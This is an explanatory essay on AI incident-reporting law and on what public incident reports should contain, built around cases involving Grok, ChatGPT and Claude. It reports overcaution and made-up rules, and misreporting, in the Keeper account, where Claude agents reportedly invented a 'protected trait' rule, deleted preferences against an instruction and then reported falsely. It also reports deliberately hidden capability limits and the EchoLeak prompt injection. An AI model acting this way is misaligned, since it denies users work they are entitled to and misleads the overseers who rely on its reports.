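Grok's posts in July 2025 are the hardest case under EU law. They attacked people because of Jewish surnames, which plainly concerns dignity and equal treatment. But the definition requires infringement of an *obligation under Union law*, so xAI's lawyers would ask which obligation was infringed and whether it bound xAI, X or the member states. False accusations against a named woman might break data-protection rules about accuracy. The argument for an infringement is weaker for Grok's posts in May, because a false claim about farm murders in South Africa is not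 in itself a breach of EU law.

Grok also gave instructions for breaking into an X user's home. If nobody acted on them, this was a *near miss*, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Developers have to include data on near misses when they report a related serious incident, but a near miss on its own does not trigger a report.

The death is the only case that fits a definition well, and it does so only in the EU. OpenAI would presumably have denied that a link between its chatbot and Adam's death was reasonably likely. The Code leaves the first judgement on that to the company, which has the most to lose from finding a link. In California, a lawyer could argue that a chatbot whose safeguards weaken over hundreds of messages is out of its developer's control. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", but its other provisions suggest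 that the legislature had in mind a model that escapes or resists human control. Aiding a suicide is a crime in California, but it isn't among the crimes listed under catastrophic risk.

### Why mass outputs fall below the thresholds

All of these laws except SB 243 start from an event with identifiable damage, such as a death, a power cut or a stolen model. They suit events like the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on another company's systems, for which the Code sets a five-day limit. But with hateful or conspiratorial output, a hundred thousand people may each read one bad answer, and perhaps none of them has an injury that a doctor could record. If some become more hostile to their neighbours, nobody can trace that to a particular reply.

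Even physical harm can slip through if it is spread out. Suppose a fault in a chatbot with 800 million weekly users seriously harmed one user in ten million. The number of victims would be

$$\frac{800{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000} = 80,$$

which is above California's figure of 50. But they would have been harmed in 80 separate conversations, and SB 53 counts only those hurt in a single incident. In the EU, each of the 80 would be a serious incident, and the Code would let the developer combine similar ones in one report.

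The AI Act's definition of a widespread infringement takes scale into account. It can cover the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three member states at once, which is fairly close to a faulty chatbot giving the same illegal answer across Europe. But the Act requires reports of widespread infringements only under Article 73, which applies to high-risk systems, and the Code's list of deadlines doesn't include them.

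High thresholds also deprive regulators of early warning. A regulator could have learned from a report on the April 2025 flattery that OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, but none of these definitions would have required a report until somebody was badly hurt.

### The case for keeping thresholds high

Free speech is the most serious objection to lower reporting thresholds, at least in the United States. If a law required reports of "hateful" or "conspiratorial" answers, officials would have to decide which answers qualified, and a company might suppress lawful opinions to avoid the paperwork. In a similar dispute in 2024, X persuaded a federal appeals court to block parts of a California law that made social-media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found that those parts probably compelled speech in violation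 of the First Amendment.

Requiring a report for every case could also produce too many reports. If OpenAI mishandled conversations with 1% of the estimated 1.2 million users a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, it would have to file 12,000 reports a week. Regulators could not read them all and could easily miss an important one. Smaller developers would also spend time on forms that they could have spent fixing the fault.

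These are good arguments against requiring a report for every bad answer, but they are weaker against requiring a single report of a common fault. A legislature could require one report whenever a developer disables a widely used chatbot, rolls it back or rewrites its instructions because of its answers to users. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have filed one report for its rollback in April 2025, and xAI would have filed one for each of its reversals in May and July. Officials would not have had to judge whether a particular answer was hateful, because the companies had already decided that something was wrong. A court might still object, but requiring a factual statement about a product failure is easier to defend than requiring a company to define disinformation.

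Such a rule would give developers a reason to delay a rollback, so it would probably need a second trigger, such as a large number of similar complaints. But it would be easy to enforce, because outsiders usually notice when a chatbot suddenly disappears or changes.

Enforcement of the existing duties is much harder to observe. No regulator appears to have fined or sued a developer over a missing incident report yet. The AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, and New York's duty has not yet begun. In California, a year without public filings could mean that nothing reportable happened, developers reported in confidence, or they failed to report. The state's first yearly summary should at least give the total number of reports.

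## What a public incident report should contain

No law yet requires developers to publish their incident reports, so what users learn depends on the company. OpenAI explained in detail why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, while xAI has never released the instruction behind Grok's "white genocide" replies. Researchers and officials have proposed fuller reports, and aviation and software engineering have their own reporting practices. These proposals and practices differ on who should investigate and what a report should include.

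### Who would investigate

Ezell and colleagues list the records an investigator needs. Activity logs hold everything that entered and left the model and the software around it, including the system prompt, retrieved pages and any written reasoning. Change logs should cover every version of the system's components, from training data to scaffolding. Records of tools, such as a search engine, show the queries the system sent and the results it received. The change log matters most for the May 2025 Grok incident, while Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions would appear in the tool records. To reproduce an incident, investigators also need the exact model version and the settings that control its randomness, and sometimes access to the weights.

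Under this proposal, the incident report would include redacted logs and identify the exact chatbot version. The developer would keep the rest and hand it over on request, probably to a regulator, which can demand records and compare companies. Ezell and colleagues concede that regulators may lack the expertise to use the records, and that nothing yet ensures that private findings reach the public.

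EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates why an incident report should explain how the model failed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The public advisories show that Copilot's filters missed the instructions, but not whether the model failed to tell them apart from the user's request or recognized the difference and followed them anyway. These two failures need different repairs.

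The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework in February 2025 so that authorities can compare reports from different countries. The framework has 29 fields, most of them optional. The OECD's definition of an incident includes harm to "communities", and it separately defines a *hazard* as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. Grok's antisemitic posts fit the OECD's definition of an incident more easily than the EU's, and ChatGPT's flattery fits the definition of a hazard. But the OECD does not investigate incidents, and its incident monitor relies on news articles, so it can record that Grok posted harmful content but not the wording of the edit.

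State attorneys general have addressed the failures described here most directly. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to OpenAI, xAI and other developers about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They wanted companies to treat these outputs much like security breaches, publishing timelines for detection and response and notifying exposed users. Companies would investigate their own incidents, but outside auditors would test models before release and could publish their findings without the company's approval. The letter is not legally binding, but the attorneys general who signed it can sue.

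The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American aviation accidents and is independent of both the airlines and their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is prevention, not blame, and a preliminary report should follow within 30 days. Investigators may also use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, described by Ezell and colleagues, to look for causes at four levels. xAI's statement on Grok in May 2025 dealt mostly with the *unsafe act*, which was the edit to the prompt. A *precondition* was an account that could change the live prompt. *Unsafe supervision* might include managers leaving that possible after a similar edit in February, and *organisational influences* might include the owner's known views on the subject.

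Software companies usually investigate their own outages, and many write *blameless postmortems*, which describe what people did and knew without assigning fault, so that engineers will speak freely. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Within three weeks, CrowdStrike explained that the update had called for a 21st input value where the software supplied only 20. Blameless postmortems work well for failures nobody intended but badly for a disputed edit, because readers then mainly need to know who ordered the change.

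### Two explanations of gibberish

Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem shows what a company can publish about ordinary faults. It covers misrouted requests, stray Thai characters, and a fault in a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a chip) that sometimes discarded the most likely next token. For each bug, Anthropic gave the dates, the affected models and the fix.

It also counted the people affected by the misrouting. Even in the worst hour most requests reached the right servers, but about 30% of the people using Claude Code during the period had at least one request misrouted. A small error rate can easily reach many users. If each request had a 0.8% chance of going astray, the initial rate, someone who sent 50 requests would be affected with a probability of

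$$1 - 0.992^{50} \approx 33\%.$$

The formula treats each request as independent, but later requests in a session tended to go to the same server as the first. At a given rate, fewer people were therefore affected than the formula would predict, but each of them was affected more often.

Anthropic also rejected a popular explanation among users, that it weakened its models when demand was high. Readers could not check this, but they could compare the published dates and platforms with their own complaints. The account was weaker on the other two bugs because it omitted the share of traffic they affected.

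Grok's users got much less information in August 2026, when the chatbot answered some of them with strings of unrelated words. Someone who asked for a PDF received several paragraphs that mentioned planets and cheese, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). Users of Grok Lite were reporting the problem by 19 August. The next day the company called it "a rare temporary generation glitch", pointed to a status page that listed no incidents, and suggested starting a fresh chat. Some users said the gibberish continued after they refreshed the page, but TechCrunch could not reproduce it.

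The statement's phrase "generation glitch" describes the symptom without explaining it. The statement gave no start time, number of affected users, cause or fix, and The American Bazaar had no further details four days later. The wording resembles the Grok account's own replies, so it may not have come from anyone who had investigated the fault. The status page's "fully operational" label could mean only that the servers were responding, regardless of what the responses contained.

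Users of Grok on X made no similar complaints, which suggests a fault in the model or servers behind Grok Lite. Either an error in choosing tokens, like Anthropic's, or a damaged copy of the weights could produce real words in a senseless order. xAI's engineers could have told outsiders the cause in one sentence.

### Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Companies sometimes make a chatbot's answers worse on purpose. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in the system card that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", and warned that the effect "will not be visible to the user". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the disclosure was on page 13. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that the launch announcement omitted this category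 of safeguard.

Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5 applied to work such as building systems that train large models or designing chips for them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* lists the methods: changing the prompt, fine-tuning a small part of the model, and adding *steering vectors*, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Anthropic's reason, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, was that Claude might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards.

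Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2026). That sounds negligible, but if the affected organisations were as busy as the average customer, the share of their own requests affected would be

$$\frac{0.03\%}{0.1\%} = 30\%.$$

If they were ten times as busy, it would be 3%. Either rate could ruin a research project, and the researchers would have no way of knowing why.

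Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". The phrase is partly unfair, because Anthropic had published the policy. But it had not told users when the policy affected an answer, so someone who got a poor result could not tell whether it came from a deliberate limit or a mistake.

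Anthropic soon backed down. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and quicker to release. It called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now go visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and software that called Claude directly would receive a reason for any refusal.

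Anthropic rewrote the passage in its *System Card* (2026) on 11 June and noted the revision in the changelog, but the cover still says 9 June. On 27 November, EconoTimes described the withdrawn controls in the present tense and cited the card of 9 June. Readers would have been less likely to make this mistake if Anthropic had kept both versions online, each marked with the dates when it applied.

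### The sabotage accusations of November 2026

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions on 9 November. Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*, which relays a TechCrunch report, states that Anthropic had used training to limit some of Fable 5.2's abilities that could accelerate AI development. Anthropic disclosed these limits in the model's documentation and said they did not affect ordinary programming.

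A limit trained into a model's weights is harder for users to notice than a block. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable 5.2 blocks a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers instead. A trained limit has no moment at which it switches on, so the company cannot mark the affected answers. The company can still disclose that the limit exists and, ideally, how much it lowers performance on which tasks.

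Later that month, several developers accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning work. An artist known as Astropulse posted two image models, one built with Claude and one with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The Claude one still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while the Gemini one produced clean pictures after 4,000. This comparison covers only one attempt with each assistant, and the step counts mean little if the two projects used different data or processed different amounts at each step. A fair test would give both assistants the same starting code many times and have people judge the results without knowing which assistant was used.

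The most detailed accusation came from Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reproduces a timeline, summarised by Neon, that Keeper's engineer drew from work logs, messages and code history. According to the timeline, Keeper's machine-learning lead said on 20 October to keep all of members' stated preferences about looks unless they hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within 90 minutes, two of Claude's helper agents had set aside ethnicity and skin tone, and one of them labelled ethnicity a "protected trait". On 22 October Claude told the engineer that skin-tone preferences would stay. A review agent then recommended leaving the decision to a human, but the agent fixing the code deleted the preferences anyway.

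According to Keeper, about 6.5% of members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. In nearly a quarter of these cases, the member also lost preferences about other traits. For example, someone who asked for "light skin and blue eyes" lost the blue eyes too. If the timeline is accurate, Claude disobeyed an instruction and gave its users false reports about the result, which is serious whether or not anyone intended it.

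Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work" (quoted in Spanish in Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic*, 2026). He attributed some of the complaints to excess caution. In a long task, Claude may invent extra rules to guide its work and keep following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its own projects. The company suggested asking Claude to review and delete the rules it had made, and promised a fix without giving a date.

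Keeper's own evidence mostly supports this explanation. A helper agent's label turned into a rule, and on 20 November a different agent applied it to a new task. The rule also discarded preferences about freckles, which Keeper's model did not track, and ideology does not explain that. The limits trained into Fable 5.2 cannot have caused the code change, which names Opus 5.5 as co-author and dates from October, before Fable 5.2 was released. Excess caution explains the false reports less well. Perhaps the agent writing to Keeper's staff had no record of what another agent had deleted, but only the full logs could establish that.

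Kozloski's audit adds little to the logs, because he had told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. Suppose that, given such a prompt, Neon reports sabotage in 70% of projects that really contain it and in 60% of projects with only ordinary bugs. A report of sabotage then multiplies the odds by only

$$\frac{0.7}{0.6} \approx 1.17,$$

which would raise a 5% suspicion to about 6%. Keeper could measure the real rates by giving Neon the same prompt with code that people had written. Claude's apologies are no better as evidence. Drew Breunig, the founder of a company called Cmpnd, told TechCrunch that a chatbot may accept blame and apologise even when its original decision was justified.

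Still, Anthropic has not shown that excess caution was the cause. It has not published a rate, the share of sessions affected or any test of the explanation. Its denial was also harder to believe because in June it had degraded answers without telling the users affected. A deliberate limit and a fault can produce the same bad code, and only the developer knows which limits it has imposed. If the developer discloses every limit with its date, outsiders can rule out some explanations, as they can for Keeper using the release date of Fable 5.2.

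The report should be equally precise about which version of the model outside testers used. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi notes that METR, which measures AI capabilities, tested an early version that was "stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". Testing a stronger version is sensible for judging the worst case, but it does not show how much ability the limits removed from the product people paid for.

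### A report form, filled in for Grok

Eight fields would cover the cases described so far, including deliberate changes. The last column shows what xAI disclosed about the May 2025 edit and marks what it omitted.

| Field | What it should contain | Grok, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Times of the change, first complaint, internal alert and fix, with the time zone | Edit at about 3:15 AM PST on 14 May. **Blank:** internal alert, removal |
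| Scope | Products and versions, number and share of answers affected, method of counting | The reply bot on X. **Blank:** number of replies; whether Grok's doubts about the Holocaust had the same cause |
| Exact change | Old and new text, or the change to data, rewards or code | An instruction to give "a specific response on a political topic". **Blank:** the wording |
| Authorisation | Role of whoever made the change, who requested and approved it, the rule in force | "Unauthorized"; someone circumvented review. **Blank:** role, any request from a manager, the rule |
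| Evidence for the cause | Logs, comparisons and ablations, with results | **Blank**, beyond a reference to a thorough investigation |
| Rejected explanations | Other causes considered and the evidence against each | **Blank** |
| Remedy | What the company changed, when, and who is responsible for it | New checks, round-the-clock monitoring, published prompts. **Blank:** completion dates, how the checks work |
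| Later check | Result of a test some months on, by someone outside the responsible team | **Blank** |

xAI put something in five of the eight fields and completed none of them. It could have filled several at almost no cost. The old and new prompts would fit on a page, and the time of removal should be in the change history.

Companies rarely list the explanations they rejected, though doing so would save outsiders much wasted effort. When ChatGPT flattered its users in April 2025, people blamed a line in the system prompt. To answer them, OpenAI could have run the new model with the old and new prompts and published the rate of flattery under each. For the November complaints, Anthropic could compare Claude's work on AI research with its work on equally long tasks unrelated to AI. If excess caution is responsible, the same problems should appear in both.

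The later check matters because a company can promise a fix during a scandal and then not carry it out. A check 30 days after xAI promised constant monitoring would have required finding out whether anyone was on duty at night, and it would have taken place before Grok's antisemitic posts.

A company can publish a report before it knows everything. It could give the timeline, scope and exact change within a few days and add the rest later, as aviation investigators do with their preliminary and final reports.

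### Objections to publishing

Some details would help attackers. If xAI explained exactly how someone got past its review, another employee could do the same until the company closed the gap. To prevent this, the company can file the details confidentially at once and publish them after the repair. This risk doesn't justify withholding the text of the May instruction, which has been useless to an attacker since xAI deleted it. It also doesn't justify hiding every active safeguard. In June, Anthropic argued for hiding its limits on AI research, but it abandoned that position within days.

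Trade secrets are a better reason for leaving things out. OpenAI might reasonably refuse to publish how it weights its reward signals, because competitors could copy a method that took years to develop. But it could publish how removing the thumbs-up signal changed the rate of flattery without revealing any weights. Anthropic disclosed a fair amount about its servers and compilers in 2025, and CrowdStrike, a security company, published the exact mismatch that crashed its customers' machines.

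Lawyers will worry more about liability, since plaintiffs can often use a company's account of a failure against it. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike within months of the outage. In aviation, US law keeps the safety board's report and its conclusions about cause out of damages suits, but the underlying facts can still be used as evidence. A similar rule for AI could protect an outside investigator's conclusions while keeping chat logs and internal test results available to families like the Raines. Protecting a company's own postmortem would be much riskier, because the company could shield its most damaging facts by recording them there first.

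The form records the person's role, such as "engineer with access to the live prompt", rather than their name, because a name would expose them to abuse, which could be severe for an incident on X. In a small team, even the role may identify the person. The company can then give the name to a regulator in confidence and publish only the person's seniority and whether a manager asked for the change. That last detail should stay in because it determines whether the company can blame the employee at all.

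A developer could also fill in every field of a report without explaining the incident. Someone at xAI could write "unauthorised" under authorisation and "prompt edit" under cause, and the document would look complete. This would be harder if an outside auditor read the logs behind a sample of reports, but auditors need workable access. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some test prompts and passed others to a weaker model. Some testers withheld their private prompts because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days. An audit agreement would therefore need separate rules for incident logs, which investigators want developers to keep, and private test prompts, which testers want deleted.

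For widely used chatbots, the most workable arrangement is for the company to write the report, because it has the records and can act within days. It would file a complete version with a regulator and publish a redacted one. An auditor whom the company cannot dismiss would check a sample of reports, along with every incident that a company blames on a rogue employee or an attacker. Those explanations are the most convenient for the company and the hardest for outsiders to test.

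### Employees who contradict the company

Managers can leave unwelcome facts out of an incident report. The fullest account of ChatGPT's flattery came partly from employees, who told reporters that colleagues had objected before the launch. The "authorisation" section of the form should therefore also record whether anyone warned against the change and how the company responded.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who worked on Grok's post-training, sued in a California court in June 2026, alleging that he was fired for raising safety concerns. *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026) summarises his complaint. Kim, now president of the Center for AI Safety, says he told company leaders that weak safeguards could lead Grok to discriminate or to spread information about weapons of mass destruction. He says xAI dismissed him shortly before he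 was due to present safety findings to its leadership in September 2025. He mainly blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who has since left, for resisting safety measures and retaliating against staff who wanted them.

These are one side's claims, and neither xAI nor its parent SpaceX had responded publicly when Mullick wrote. xAI may have dismissed Kim for other reasons, and he has a financial interest in the dispute because he is seeking damages. The dates of his warnings could still make the case useful to others. A message about discriminatory answers sent before 8 July 2025 would show that xAI knew of the risk before Grok praised Hitler. A later message would not show this, because Kim could have learned of the problem from the news.

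Legal protection for such employees has gaps when they report problems with chatbots. California's SB 53 has protected certain safety staff at frontier developers since January 2026, but only when they report a danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the act itself. The state's older whistleblower law covers employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of some law. If a manager had ordered the May 2025 edit, an engineer who revealed it might have had no protection under either law, because telling a chatbot to talk about "white genocide" is not a catastrophic risk and may not be illegal.

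Aviation has an alternative for people in that position. NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and other staff, removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A similar channel for AI companies would let an engineer correct a false incident report without going to a newspaper, if the body that received the correction could then ask for the logs.
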